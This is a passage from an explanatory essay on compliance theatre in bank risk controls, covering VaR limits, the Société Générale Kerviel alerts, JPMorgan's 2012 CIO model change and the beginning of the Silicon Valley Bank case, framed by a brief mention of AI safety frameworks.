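# Compliance theatre in bank risk management, and whether AI safety teams face the same dynamics

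## How bank risk limits are meant to work, and what counts as compliance theatre

Compliance theatre is control activity that people carry out and record without changing how much risk their organisation takes. The best-documented cases come from banks. A large bank sets limits on how much its traders and clients may put at risk, measures their positions every day and has committees to deal with anyone who exceeds the limits. Several banks have lost billions of dollars while all these controls were operating. Staff had logged, discussed and answered the warnings, but the positions had stayed as large as before.

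AI developers have begun to build something similar. They publish safety frameworks, which set out what safeguards a model needs given its capabilities and who decides, and they employ teams to apply them. We don't yet know whether those teams face the same pressures as bank risk staff, and to find out, we first need to understand how bank risk controls work when they work as intended.

### One position, from trade to cut

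Before its traders buy anything, a bank decides how much it is willing to lose. Lehman Brothers, which later failed, described this step in *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a presentation for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Lehman defined its risk appetite as the revenue it was "prepared to lose" in a year. Management started with budgeted revenue, then subtracted what a slowdown in client business might cost and the revenue needed to pay staff and give shareholders a minimum return. The remainder was the limit for the whole firm, which risk managers and business heads together divided into limits for divisions and businesses.

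In an invented example, a trader on one such desk buys $200 million of shares, and the desk has a $5 million limit on its value at risk (VaR). VaR is an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, here 5 in 100. To calculate it, the risk system takes the last 100 trading days, applies each day's percentage price move to today's holding and ranks the results. If the six largest falls were 4.0, 3.1, 2.6, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0 per cent, the sixth would mean a loss of $4 million on the $200 million holding. Only five of the 100 days were worse, so the one-day VaR at 95 per cent is $4 million, which is within the limit.

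That figure doesn't measure how much the trader could lose on the other five days, or on a day unlike any in the sample. Banks therefore also run stress tests, which calculate what a portfolio would lose in a specified bad scenario. If shares suddenly fall 20%, the trader's holding loses $40 million, ten times its VaR. The bank can test for such a fall without thinking it likely. Goldman Sachs' *June 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, notes that a stress scenario may have no implied probability, unlike VaR. Goldman also generally assumes in these tests that it cannot sell or hedge as prices fall.

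Now the trader buys another $100 million of shares.

| Position | Sixth-worst daily fall | One-day VaR at 95% | Loss if shares fall 20% | Against the $5 million VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2.0% | $4 million | $40 million | Within |
| $300 million | 2.0% | $6 million | $60 million | Breach |
| $250 million, after a sale | 2.0% | $5 million | $50 million | At the limit |
| $200 million, in a rougher market | 3.0% | $6 million | $40 million | Breach |

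The reading of $6 million is a limit breach. JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis* for 2025 describes a typical process for handling one. Staff must promptly report the breach to the people who approved the limit, including senior management and the bank's market risk group. That group then consults senior colleagues about how to bring the position back within the limit. If the people at one level cannot settle the matter, they escalate it, or pass it up, to someone with the authority to stop it. Large exposures and serious breaches may go to a risk committee, a group of senior staff or directors that reviews them and decides what to do.

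If the limit works as intended, someone with that authority tells the trader to sell $50 million of shares. VaR falls to $5 million and the stress loss falls from $60 million to $50 million. The sale is the only step since the purchase that reduces what the bank can lose. A hedge, which is a second position that gains when the first one loses, would also reduce it. The measurement, the notice and the meeting matter because they can lead to a sale or a hedge.

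Written policies usually also let managers respond to a breach without cutting the position. JPMorgan's managers may cut the risk or temporarily raise the limit to allow for more client business or a more volatile market. Goldman's may cut the position "and/or" raise the limit, temporarily or permanently, "if warranted". In the example, raising the limit to $6 million would end the breach just as a sale would, but the bank would still stand to lose $60 million in the crash. A hard limit prevents this by requiring a cut after a breach, while a soft limit requires only a report or a discussion. The main case for soft limits is that forced selling in a bad market can be expensive. Managers can also lower the measured risk by changing the model used to calculate it, as JPMorgan did in 2012 before it suffered large losses.

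The last row of the table shows why some discretion is hard to avoid. The trader has bought nothing new, but the market has become more volatile. The sixth-worst fall in the sample has grown from 2% to 3%, so the same $200 million of shares now breaches the limit. Higher volatility also raised Goldman's average VaR from $112 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $120 million in the second, although the bank had reduced its exposures. VaR also depends on the history a bank uses. JPMorgan looks back over twelve months, while Goldman samples five years and gives recent days more weight, so the two banks could arrive at different VaRs for an identical holding.

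### Three lines of defence

Banks divide this work among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The standard description is in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. The first line is the business itself, where traders and their managers take the risk and answer for it. The second line is independent of the business and contains a risk management function and a compliance function. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two work.

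In the second line, risk staff measure exposures and monitor them against limits, while compliance staff make sure the bank obeys laws, regulations and its own internal policies. A risk manager would call the trader about the $6 million reading, and a compliance officer would call about a purchase made on inside information. "Compliance" in "compliance theatre" covers both jobs, since a risk limit is also a rule that people can satisfy on paper.

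The second line's authority should come from its independence. The Basel Committee wants risk staff to have no part in generating revenue and their pay to be set independently of the businesses they watch. The chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, and the bank should decide in advance what follows a breach, including escalation, notice to the board and discipline for excessive risk-taking. Even a bank's formal rules can be looser than these standards. At Lehman, the heads of the businesses helped to set the limits that applied to them.

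### Overshoots, breaches and exceptions

A day's loss larger than VaR, or an overshoot, is an ordinary event and is not the same as a limit breach, though people often confuse the two. At a 95% confidence level, a bank should expect overshoots on 5% of trading days, or about 12 or 13 days a year. JPMorgan counted 12 in the 259 days it tested in 2025, almost exactly the expected number. Goldman had only one in the 123 trading days of the first half of 2026, when about six would be expected. This is partly because Goldman includes the day's income from client trading, which is usually positive, when it compares its results with VaR, while JPMorgan leaves that income out.

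A limit breach occurs when a risk measure exceeds its ceiling, which can happen even on a very profitable day. According to *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*, a report on the trade news site Risk.net, the bank exceeded its internal limit 16 times in one turbulent half-year and made more than $100 million from trading on each of 40 days in the same period. Goldman responded by temporarily raising the limit. This is an example of an exception, which is permission to stay above a limit or be held to a looser one, either temporarily or permanently.

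The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Banks call an overshoot a "VaR exception" or a "backtesting exception", even though nobody has given permission for anything. Backtesting is the daily comparison of results with the previous day's VaR. Journalists also confuse overshoots with limit breaches. The Risk.net article *JP Morgan's VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1* describes two days on which losses were 154% and 115% of VaR. Those overshoots are not evidence that any limit was breached.

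Goldman's account of the first half of 2026 includes all three events. The bank had one overshoot. Its firmwide VaR also exceeded the limit once, mainly because of volatility. The bank changed the limit too, temporarily because of the volatility and permanently to support client business, particularly in shares. Only the limit changes involved deciding how much risk to allow.

### What counts as compliance theatre

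The phrase "compliance theatre" comes from "security theatre", which the security technologist Bruce Schneier coined in the book *Beyond Fear* (2003). Popik's *Security Theater* quotes the book's description of countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". One of Schneier's examples, in Mother Jones' *Bruce Schneier on security theater vs. real security*, is the guard who checks photo identification in an office lobby, although no one has explained what danger this averts. The best-known target was the airport checkpoint, and *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), a magazine profile, records Schneier's complaint that travellers were pouring out their water and taking off their shoes at a cost of billions of dollars, with little gain in safety. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) contrasted such measures with the ordinary intelligence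 and police work that caught plotters in London who planned to bring down airliners with liquid explosives, and that would have caught them whatever target or method they had chosen.

For a bank, positions are a more useful test of compliance theatre than the feeling on which Schneier's definition depends. A control is compliance theatre if someone performed it and the bank took the same risk as it would have without it. In the example, both conditions hold if the committee meets, minutes the breach and raises the limit to $6 million, and the trader would have kept the $300 million of shares anyway.

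Whether a control is compliance theatre depends on whether it changes what the bank does, not on the motive behind it. Lehman capped the potential loss on any single transaction at $200 million in a quarter, and said it did so to avoid bad publicity and a loss of confidence in its risk controls. That reason is about appearances, but a deal that might exceed the cap needed approval from the firm's Executive Committee, and if the committee ever rejected such a deal or made it smaller, the control was real. A risk manager can also sincerely believe in a control that changes nothing.

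The second condition is harder to apply than it looks, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the control. On most days, nothing calls for a limit to be enforced. Goldman did not breach or change its firmwide VaR limit at any point in 2025. Traders may have held back because they knew the limit was there, in which case it worked every day without leaving a trace. Or the limit may have been so far above the risk they wanted to take that it made no difference. The useful evidence comes from occasions when there was a reason for the control to constrain what people did.

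Three other kinds of failure can produce the same losses, and they call for different remedies:

- **Concealment by a trader.** A trader books fictitious trades that appear to offset a real position, and risk staff see a VaR of $2 million when the true figure is $20 million. They might well have cut the position had they known of it. In compliance theatre the people answering the alarm have the facts, or could get them with ordinary diligence.
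- **An honest error in a model.** The hundred days in the sample happen to be calm and the VaR comes out too low, but the desk sells whenever the reading passes $5 million. The limit does change the risk taken, though it holds it to the wrong level. The case is different if managers chose the model because it gave a lower number.
- **A missing control.** Nobody set a limit on the exposure, so nobody performed anything. Lehman told its regulator that VaR did not capture "correlation risk" well, meaning the danger that prices stop moving together in the way they usually do, and that it was still developing stress measures for it.

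Real cases mix these. A trader's concealment may go undetected for years because the staff whose job is to confirm trades send queries and file the answers but never follow them up.

A deeper difficulty is that accepting a breach may be the right decision. The Basel Committee expressly allows a bank to exceed its risk limits for a time if the risk function reports material cases to the board and keeps monitoring the positions. Breaches can also be ordinary. Lehman's own figures for 28 February 2005 show four businesses over their limits on estimated annual loss: interest-rate products ($328 million against a limit of $300 million), mortgage trading ($370 million against $350 million), a proprietary trading desk ($107 million against $100 million) and a book of corporate share positions ($130 million against $35 million). The firm as a whole was at $1,411 million, about two-thirds of its $2,100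 million limit, partly because losses on different desks seldom occur together.

Three of those excesses were small, and a sensible manager might have let them run for a few days. The fourth was nearly four times its limit, but that book included shares from offerings Lehman was helping to sell, which a bank normally expects to pass on to investors. The breaches alone don't prove compliance theatre, and they don't help explain Lehman's collapse three years later.

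A committee that weighed a breach carefully and accepted it leaves much the same minutes as a committee that would have accepted anything. They differ in whether worse facts would have changed the decision, which is rarely clear from a single case. A series of decisions can make it clearer by showing whether any breach ever led to a sale against the desk's wishes and whether temporary limit increases expired on schedule. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does, or between what it does and the purpose of doing it. Showing that such a gap has lasted also requires a series of decisions.

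## Checks completed as written that found nothing

Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, has published such a series. Between June 2006 and January 2008, its control departments handled 74 alerts about the trades of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in the equity derivatives division. Staff nearly always followed their procedures. Over the same period, Kerviel built up hidden positions of as much as €49 billion, which cost the bank €4.9 billion in January 2008. *Mission Green* (2008), the final report by the bank's own inspectors, lists the alerts and explains why they did not expose him sooner.

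### How fictitious trades hid the real ones

Kerviel's job was to trade turbo warrants, which let clients bet on the price of a share or an index, and to hedge the risk this left with the bank. His desk had a limit of €125 million on its net position, which is what remains after opposing positions cancel out. From early 2007 he used futures, contracts whose value follows a share index such as Germany's DAX, to bet on a fall in the market. The bet stood at €5.6 billion at the end of March and €28 billion at the end of June. He closed it in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October and finished the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. In January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise. The market fell, and the bank lost €6.4 billion closing the position, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the previous year's profit.

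The futures were real and appeared in the bank's systems, so Kerviel entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction to bring the net position back down. The inspectors counted 947 such entries. None could stay in the system for long, because someone would eventually ask the counterparty, the other party to the trade, to confirm it. Kerviel picked trades that the bank confirmed late or not at all. Some had a start date weeks away, and staff sought confirmation only a few days before the start date. Some named ClickOptions, a subsidiary whose books the bank compared with its own once a month. Others gave the counterparty as "pending". He cancelled the trades before anyone could confirm them and entered new ones.

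He also had to hide his profits. On 1 March 2007 he recorded a fictitious purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a fictitious sale of the same number at €53. Together they produced a false loss of €22.7 million to offset his real gains.

### What staff did with the alerts

The inspectors defined an alert as any email exchange that involved control departments and revealed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 of the 74 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. The interim list published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) adds up to 75, which may be why press counts differ. In the final report, the inspectors identified only three cases in which staff had failed to follow procedure.

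The monthly comparison with ClickOptions produced five of the alerts. In January 2007 an accountant found that the two sets of books differed by €7 million. A colleague found another difference of €7 million in April, then one of €242 million in May, two of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in June, and one of €0.8 billion in July. The procedure required the accountants to ask the operations division, which processes trades, for an explanation. Operations attributed the differences to errors in naming the counterparty. The accountants accepted this and did not tell their superiors, even when the amounts were high. A misnamed counterparty could plausibly explain a €7 million difference, but by June the amounts were many times the €43 million that Kerviel officially earned in all of 2007.

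Other alerts reached more senior people in the bank. In April 2007 operations staff found a gap of €95 million between the trading system and the accounts, most of it from three DAX futures with a "pending" counterparty. An accountant asked for proof, and the accounts committee heard that Kerviel was using fictitious futures and forwards, which he justified by citing expired warrants. The word "fictitious" did not necessarily suggest fraud, because staff also used placeholder entries for legitimate purposes. In May an operations employee reported a discrepancy involving 74,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €15 billion at the value the inspectors used elsewhere. Kerviel forwarded this employee two forged emails that month and two more in July. Staff also told two of the managers above Kerviel about the anomalies, which he had explained incoherently, but neither manager reacted.

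The last alerts began with eight fictitious forwards, which are private agreements to trade later at a fixed price. Kerviel had first recorded ClickOptions as the counterparty, but in early January 2008 he changed it to an outside broker. *Rapport au Premier ministre concernant les enseignements à tirer des événements* (2008), by France's finance minister, suggests that Kerviel wanted to avoid questions about differences between the group's own accounts at the year end. The change made the trades visible to the staff who monitored how much the bank could lose if a counterparty failed to pay.

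On 7 January their daily report showed a risk of €2.3 billion on the broker, so large that they suspected an error. They passed the alert to a support team in the trading division, whose job was to investigate such breaches. A member of that team asked Kerviel about it the next day. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late" and that he would rebook the trades. She later admitted to the inspectors that she had not understood the answer. On 9 January a colleague asked him twice to put the position in order, and that evening he said he had cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared from the next day's report. The support team told the risk department that the problem was resolved, without saying what it had been, and the department closed the matter.

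The issue resurfaced only because accountants in another department, who were working out how much capital the bank needed, used a file sent on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades. On 15 January their calculation showed an extra requirement so large that they asked the support team about it, and the team forwarded its emails with Kerviel. This time the accountants kept asking. One of them wrote to operations on 16 January that the values were "hyper significant", and nine minutes later someone in operations replied that everything was fine from their point of view. Another team reported that it had received confirmations, which were in fact forged, and that the entries matched them.

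At a meeting on 17 January, Kerviel learned that the requirement was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker. He then said that the real counterparty was a different bank, which cut the requirement to about €390 million. The next day the accountants took the problem to the trading division, where an employee who couldn't follow the emails went to question Kerviel in person. After a meeting that evening, a colleague offered to call someone he knew at the bank Kerviel had named. The call, on Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trade did not exist.

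### A check defined by its output

Most of these checks were meant to make sure that the bank's records matched real trades and real risks. A procedure has to turn that purpose into a task someone can finish, and staff came to treat finishing the task as confirmation that the records were accurate.

| What staff checked | Alerts | What usually closed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk against limits | 25 | The reading returned to normal |
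| Trading system against the accounts | 13 | Kerviel explained or corrected the difference |
| Trading system against processing records | 10 | Kerviel explained the incomplete entry |
| Large changes in account balances | 7 | Management data accounted for the balance |
| Details of new trades | 6 | Kerviel explained the error |
| Parent bank's books against ClickOptions' | 5 | Operations gave an explanation |
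| Other checks | 8 | Various, such as a matching invoice |

The person under scrutiny could often produce the result a check required. Kerviel replied to staff whose task was to obtain a reply, and he removed discrepancies by cancelling the trades that had caused them, which removed the evidence but left his real position unchanged. PwC (2008), the accounting firm that advised the committee of directors overseeing the inquiry, concluded that staff had confused resolving discrepancies with checking whether the explanations were true.

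One check produced a correct result but missed the fraud. In December 2007 Kerviel himself asked operations why he was paying €1.2 million in brokerage commissions. The procedure required staff to compare the charge with the brokers' invoices. The amounts matched because the futures that generated the fees were real. Staff were surprised by the size of the fees, but they had completed the comparison and did not tell their superiors.

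The compliance department handled letters from outside in much the same way. In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange on which Kerviel traded DAX futures, asked about his strategy and mentioned purchases of 6,000 contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The department obtained his explanation and sent it to his manager to verify. The manager did not react to the size of the trades. The replies Eurex received did not fully answer its questions.

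Dividing the work made the pattern harder to see. France's bank supervisor, the Commission bancaire, found that the control units were organised by product and had no overall view of a desk's unresolved anomalies (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). They also had no system for noticing that many anomalies came from the same trader. Kerviel varied his methods so that he would seldom have to answer the same people twice. Some employees, including the accountant who handled the ClickOptions differences from April to July, did see several related anomalies but could still treat each one as a separate task.

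They were also reluctant to repeat another unit's work. The accountant who sent the "hyper significant" email later described it as "an excess of zealousness", because another team had already checked the entries. That team had compared them with forged documents. Each unit could reasonably believe that a colleague had established whether the trades were real, although nobody had.

The bank's rules did make trading managers responsible for monitoring positions continuously, and they had a database of the day's trades and a tool that explained profits and losses. But Kerviel's desk manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the post empty until April, just as the large positions began. In March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main portfolio. The new manager had no experience supervising traders. This manager checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but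 did not regularly use the other tools. The inspectors thought that using them regularly would have exposed the fraud.

Credit Suisse's client reviews also became perfunctory before the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021. Staff can keep producing the output a check requires for years if nobody compares it with what the check was supposed to find out.

### How much of the failure was deceit

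Kerviel received a five-year prison sentence for offences including forgery and breach of trust. Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016) acknowledged weaknesses in the bank's controls but maintained that they had failed because of his deliberate fraud. An appeal court in Versailles rejected Kerviel's argument that the bank had been complicit. Dufour's *Affaire Kerviel* (2016) reported that he could not explain why the bank would have instigated positions like his, or why he had gone to such lengths to hide them. But the court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million. According to Mediapart's *French court slashes SocGen trader Jérôme Kerviel's damages to bank*, the court found that the bank's "multiple faults" had played "a major and decisive role".

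Deceit explains some of the failure, since a clerk who receives a convincing forged confirmation has done a real check and been cheated. But the inspectors found only seven forged emails, against 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, so Kerviel must have settled many of those alerts simply by explaining or cancelling something. Staff didn't need to detect a forgery to notice that they hadn't understood his answer. The Commission bancaire found that the control units held data that could have revealed the positions if they had checked it trader by trader.

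Other warnings were visible. On 24 October 2007 risk staff told Kerviel and two of his managers that the desk had exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million because of shares held overnight. Kerviel confirmed the breach in a reply, and his desk manager did not investigate why he held the shares. Kerviel also reported €25 million of profit for 2007 from trading for the bank's own account. The inspectors could trace only about €3 million of it to the strategy he was supposed to be using, and he had hidden where the rest came from.

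Part of the failure came from missing controls. Nobody routinely checked cancelled trades, trades with distant start dates or the gross size of positions (their total before subtracting offsetting trades). The inspectors thought such checks would probably have revealed the fraud. The Commission bancaire also objected that the desk had no limit on gross positions and that staff treated its existing limits as warning indicators, even though the desk often breached them.

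The 74 alerts look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. Trading volumes had doubled in a year, the operations teams were short of staff and genuine recording errors were common. The inspectors gave no comparable count for other traders, so we can't tell how unusual Kerviel's total was. Although staff could not have telephoned a counterparty about every missing name, they could have called when a discrepancy reached hundreds of millions of euros. However, their procedures did not require them to do more about a large discrepancy than a small one.

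The finding that staff rarely broke procedure also warrants caution, because it came from the bank's own inspectors and partly suited the bank. The supervisor was harsher, reprimanding Société Générale and fining it €4 million for serious failings that went beyond individual mistakes and had made the fraud possible. But it agreed with the inspectors' central point that control staff prioritized clearing anomalies and did not investigate them deeply enough.

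The cleared alerts of 2007 therefore largely fit the definition of compliance theatre, even though most of the staff seem to have acted in good faith. Staff carried out and recorded the checks while the hidden position grew from €5.6 billion to €28 billion in three months. The inspectors did not attribute Kerviel's later reductions in August and November to any control. The capital calculation of January 2008 did lead to the discovery and sale of the positions. The monthly comparison with ClickOptions found nothing all year, but it may have helped too. If the finance minister was right about why Kerviel switched to an outside broker, the comparison led him to make the switch that exposed him.

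## Changing the measurement instead of the position

Kerviel brought his desk's readings back to normal by entering fictitious trades. A bank can get the same result openly, with real trades and signed approvals, by changing how it measures a position's risk.

A reading is the size of the position multiplied by its measured risk per unit, m. If the limit on the reading is L, the largest position the bank permits is L/m. The trader in the earlier example had a limit of $5 million and held shares with a VaR of 2 cents per dollar, so the largest permitted holding was $5 million divided by 0.02, or $250 million. If the bank adopts a new model that puts the VaR at 1 cent per dollar and nobody changes the limit, the trader may hold $500 million. Halving m doubles the permitted position, just as doubling L would.

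A much smaller change can end a breach. The trader's $300 million of shares had a reading of $6 million. If a new model lowered m from 2 cents to 1.6, the reading would fall to $4.8 million, and the trader could buy another $12.5 million of shares before reaching the limit. In a crash, the bank would still lose as much on the original $300 million.

Raising L and lowering m have the same effect on what a trader can hold, but they look different to the people who approve them. A manager who raises a limit accepts more risk and signs for it. A specialist who approves a model judges whether the method is technically sound, and may never discuss how large the position should be.

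Sometimes m ought to fall. If the old model overstated the risk by a factor of two, the limit was holding the desk to half the risk its managers thought they had allowed. But managers usually choose a limit after looking at readings from the model in use, so the limit already takes that model's caution into account. To keep the permitted position the same after a model change, they would have to cut L in the same proportion as m. (This assumes that the mix of positions stays the same. In a portfolio whose positions partly offset one another, m also depends on the mix.)

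### The portfolio JPMorgan wanted to shrink

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. A team in its London office also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, mostly contracts on indices of company debt. The buyer of such a contract pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if companies in the index default. The portfolio was supposed to gain when companies got into trouble, which would offset some of the bank's losses elsewhere. It made a profit every year from 2007 to 2011, about $2 billion in total, according to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank's first detailed account of what went wrong.

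In late 2011 senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators work out how much capital a bank needs. The traders could have closed positions, but they tried to offset the protection they had bought by selling protection on companies with good credit ratings. This reduced some risks on paper but made the portfolio larger. They also bought more protection against defaults on some of the riskier slices of the indices.

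The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the portfolio's net notional size, the face value of the debt covered after subtracting opposing trades, grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion at the end of March 2012. In January 2012, team members were already calling the size "scary" in emails and complaining that the portfolio was not behaving as intended. One suggested letting it "simply die", even though this would mean accepting some losses.

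The traders kept adding to it. By early April the positions were so large that newspapers were writing about the "London Whale", the market's nickname for one of the traders, Bruno Iksil.

### How a new model ended the breach

In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. According to an internal email about the breach, VaR had risen steadily since the end of December because the team had been adding positions in an index of companies with lower credit ratings. The breach came from these added positions, rather than from a more volatile market raising the VaR of an unchanged holding.

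JPMorgan's written rule, set out in a March 2012 presentation on market risk limits, required a business in breach to take "immediate steps toward reducing its exposure" unless everyone who had granted or received the limit gave a one-off approval. The bank used that exception, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary rise in the firm's value-at-risk (VaR) limit to $140 million. The Chief Investment Office (CIO) also had its own limit raised temporarily, to $105 million. JPMorgan later explained that management had raised the firm's limit "in anticipation of lower VaR" from a new CIO model.

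Staff had been waiting for that model. In an email about the readings for 9 January, one of them noted that the model gave a VaR of about $70 million and hoped for approval "as we speak". Another email, sent later that month, included a request for continued "pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the specialists who had to approve the model. A third, about the figures for 26 January, gave an estimate of about $76 million for the CIO's total VaR under the new method, compared with the more than $115 million reported. Its writer expected approval the following Monday and wrote, "Limit issues should therefore cease".

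After the approval, the CIO's VaR for 27 January fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the team had not sold anything to reduce it.

Risk staff had proposed cutting the CIO's limit to $70 million to go with the new model, but the bank never lowered it. The table applies the L/m arithmetic to the readings for 27 January, assuming that the mix of positions stayed the same.

| Model | Limit | Reading | What the limit implied |
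|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $95 million | $132 million | Cut the position by 28% |
| Old | $105 million (temporary) | $132 million | Cut the position by 20% |
| New | $95 million (kept) | $66 million | Room to grow by 44% |
| New | $70 million (proposed) | $66 million | Room to grow by 6% |
| New | $47.5 million (equivalent to the old $95 million) | $66 million | Cut the position by 28% |

To comply with the limit, the traders had needed to cut the position by more than a quarter, but after the measurement changed they could increase it by almost half. Even the proposed $70 million limit would have allowed a position 47% larger than the old limit did. That would have left little room to add to the existing position, but the traders would not have had to undo any of January's purchases.

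### What the model reviewers checked

The CIO developed the new model itself between August and November 2011, and a separate Model Review Group examined it until late January. JPMorgan Chase found that this review had focused on the method and on test results that the CIO supplied. The reviewers relied on the CIO to run the old and new models side by side and to make sure the new one worked reliably in daily use. Their policy was based on the assumption that the CIO's systems were as strong as those of the bank's client businesses, but they were not. The CIO's own risk managers might have compensated for the limited review, but they left the testing to the traders' side and did little to challenge the results.

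The reviewers noticed that staff ran the calculation by hand in spreadsheets. They approved the model with action plans listing improvements the CIO had to make, but the CIO never completed them. As at Société Générale, staff finished their task without establishing what it was for. The reviewers had examined a method on paper, although the bank's limit depended on the number a spreadsheet produced each day.

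The spreadsheet used to calculate VaR contained errors. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, instead of by their average as the model's developer had intended. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the change of 1 by the average of 2.5 gives a movement of 40%, but dividing it by the sum of 5 gives 20%. The error always halves the movement, and smaller movements produce a lower VaR.

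Nobody caught this for more than three months. The bank's central risk managers took control of the portfolio at the end of April. In early May, staff found errors in the model and went back to the old one. JPMorgan had published the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million, and it revised the figure to $129 million.

### The case for changing the model

CIO staff had reasons unrelated to the breach for wanting a new model. They thought the old one was too conservative. In the previous year, the CIO's losses had not once exceeded its VaR, when 12 or 13 overshoots would have been normal. If the old model had been accurate and each day's result independent of the others, the chance of a year without any overshoots would have been about three in a million. Trading days are not independent, but a count of zero is still strong evidence that the old VaR was too high.

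The timing was also less suspicious than it looks from the January emails. The CIO started work on the model five months before the breach, to prepare for new international capital rules known as Basel 2.5. JPMorgan Chase expected even a correctly built version to lower the CIO's VaR. The spreadsheet errors lowered it further.

This defence justifies looking for a better model but not leaving the limit at $95 million, as the staff who proposed $70 million evidently understood. It also relies on the losses of 2011, when the portfolio was far smaller. A model that was too cautious for the old portfolio could still be wrong about the new one, which the traders had made larger and more complicated within weeks.

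Neither model accounted for the danger that the new portfolio would be hard to sell. A one-day VaR is most useful for positions that traders can sell quickly. According to an April 2012 email, the CIO's $82.2 billion position in one American index equalled 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index, and its $35 billion position in a European one equalled 8 to 12 days. If the CIO had done a quarter of all trading in the American index, it would have needed 40 to 60 trading days to get out, and other traders would have moved prices against it as soon as they noticed.

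The uneven way staff treated accuracy does look bad. They pressed the reviewers to replace a model whose readings they thought were too high, but once the replacement was giving low readings, they did not finish the work needed to make those readings reliable.

### The other alarms

The CIO also exceeded limits other than VaR. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and loss thresholds in the first four months of 2012. One limit capped how much the portfolio would lose if the cost of credit protection moved slightly, and by mid-April the CIO had exceeded it by more than 1,000%. CIO traders and risk staff often responded to bad readings by disputing the measure.

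Early in 2012, JPMorgan's comprehensive risk measure estimated that the Chief Investment Office's portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in an extremely bad year. A senior risk manager in that office dismissed the results as "garbage". The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The two figures are so close partly by luck, because the measure was not a forecast. But the estimate was of the right order of magnitude, and it should have prompted someone to look at the positions.

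The CIO also contested the figure that management had originally told it to reduce. It calculated the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $20.9 billion on 16 January, while the bank's central quantitative team had reported an average of $40.3 billion for December. A higher figure meant more pressure to sell. A March email warned that the team would be unable to defend its positions if it actually had to reduce the portfolio, and then said, "We need to win on the methodology". Another document in the Senate's collection proposed splitting the trades into two books for the capital calculation, and included a question about the date from which the bank should recalculate.

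The CIO had one loss threshold for a single day and another for the total over five days. The design was weak because the five-day total left out any day on which the loss exceeded the one-day threshold. The invented figures below show the effect, with a one-day threshold of $60 million and a five-day threshold of $100 million.

| Day | Steady week: loss | Violent week: loss | Violent week: amount counted in the five-day total |
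|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $25 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Tuesday | $25 million | $70 million | $0 |
| Wednesday | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Thursday | $25 million | $65 million | $0 |
| Friday | $25 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $125 million | $200 million | $65 million |

The steady week breaches the five-day threshold, but the violent week does not, although the desk lost $75 million more. A five-day threshold exists to catch losses that mount up, and this one left out the largest. The rule does prevent a single bad day from setting off two alarms, and managers would still receive notices for Tuesday and Thursday in the violent week. JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded similar products, had stricter loss limits.

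Every loss threshold also depends on the prices that traders use to value their positions. Dealers quote a lower price for buying these contracts from a client and a higher one for selling them. Traders usually value a position near the middle of that range, but by March the CIO's traders were choosing prices at the favourable end. On a portfolio of $157 billion, a price difference of 0.1% is worth $157 million. One email that month described the gap between reported and actual results as "material ($600–800M)".

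A control group in the finance department checked whether each of the traders' prices fell within a set distance of the market, so prices at the edge of the range could pass. On 10 April the desk reported a loss for the day of $5.7 million, then revised it to $394.7 million. JPMorgan later restated its first-quarter earnings and acknowledged that the traders might have been trying to avoid showing the full loss.

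Mispricing of this kind is closer to Kerviel's concealment than to the model change, because the traders' managers did not know about it. Senior managers did know about the model change. They knew that VaR had breached its limit and which positions were responsible, and they expected a new calculation to solve the problem.

It is harder to tell whether the old model would have stopped the trades. Breaches of other limits had not stopped them, so managers might have raised the VaR limit again. But the CIO dealt with breaches of its credit-spread limits internally, whereas the VaR breach had gone to the chief executive. Under the old model and a limit of $95 million, senior management would have had to keep renewing an exception for a growing portfolio. The new model showed no breach for them to discuss, and at a business review in February they spent little time on the portfolio and heard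 that it was well positioned. The CIO's managers ordered the traders to stop only on 23 March, when nearly all the positions were in place.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

JPMorgan absorbed its loss, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups, failed because of a risk it had changed its way of measuring instead of reducing. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes how the risk built up. Start-ups raised large sums from investors and deposited them at SVB, which put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Its securities holdings grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021.

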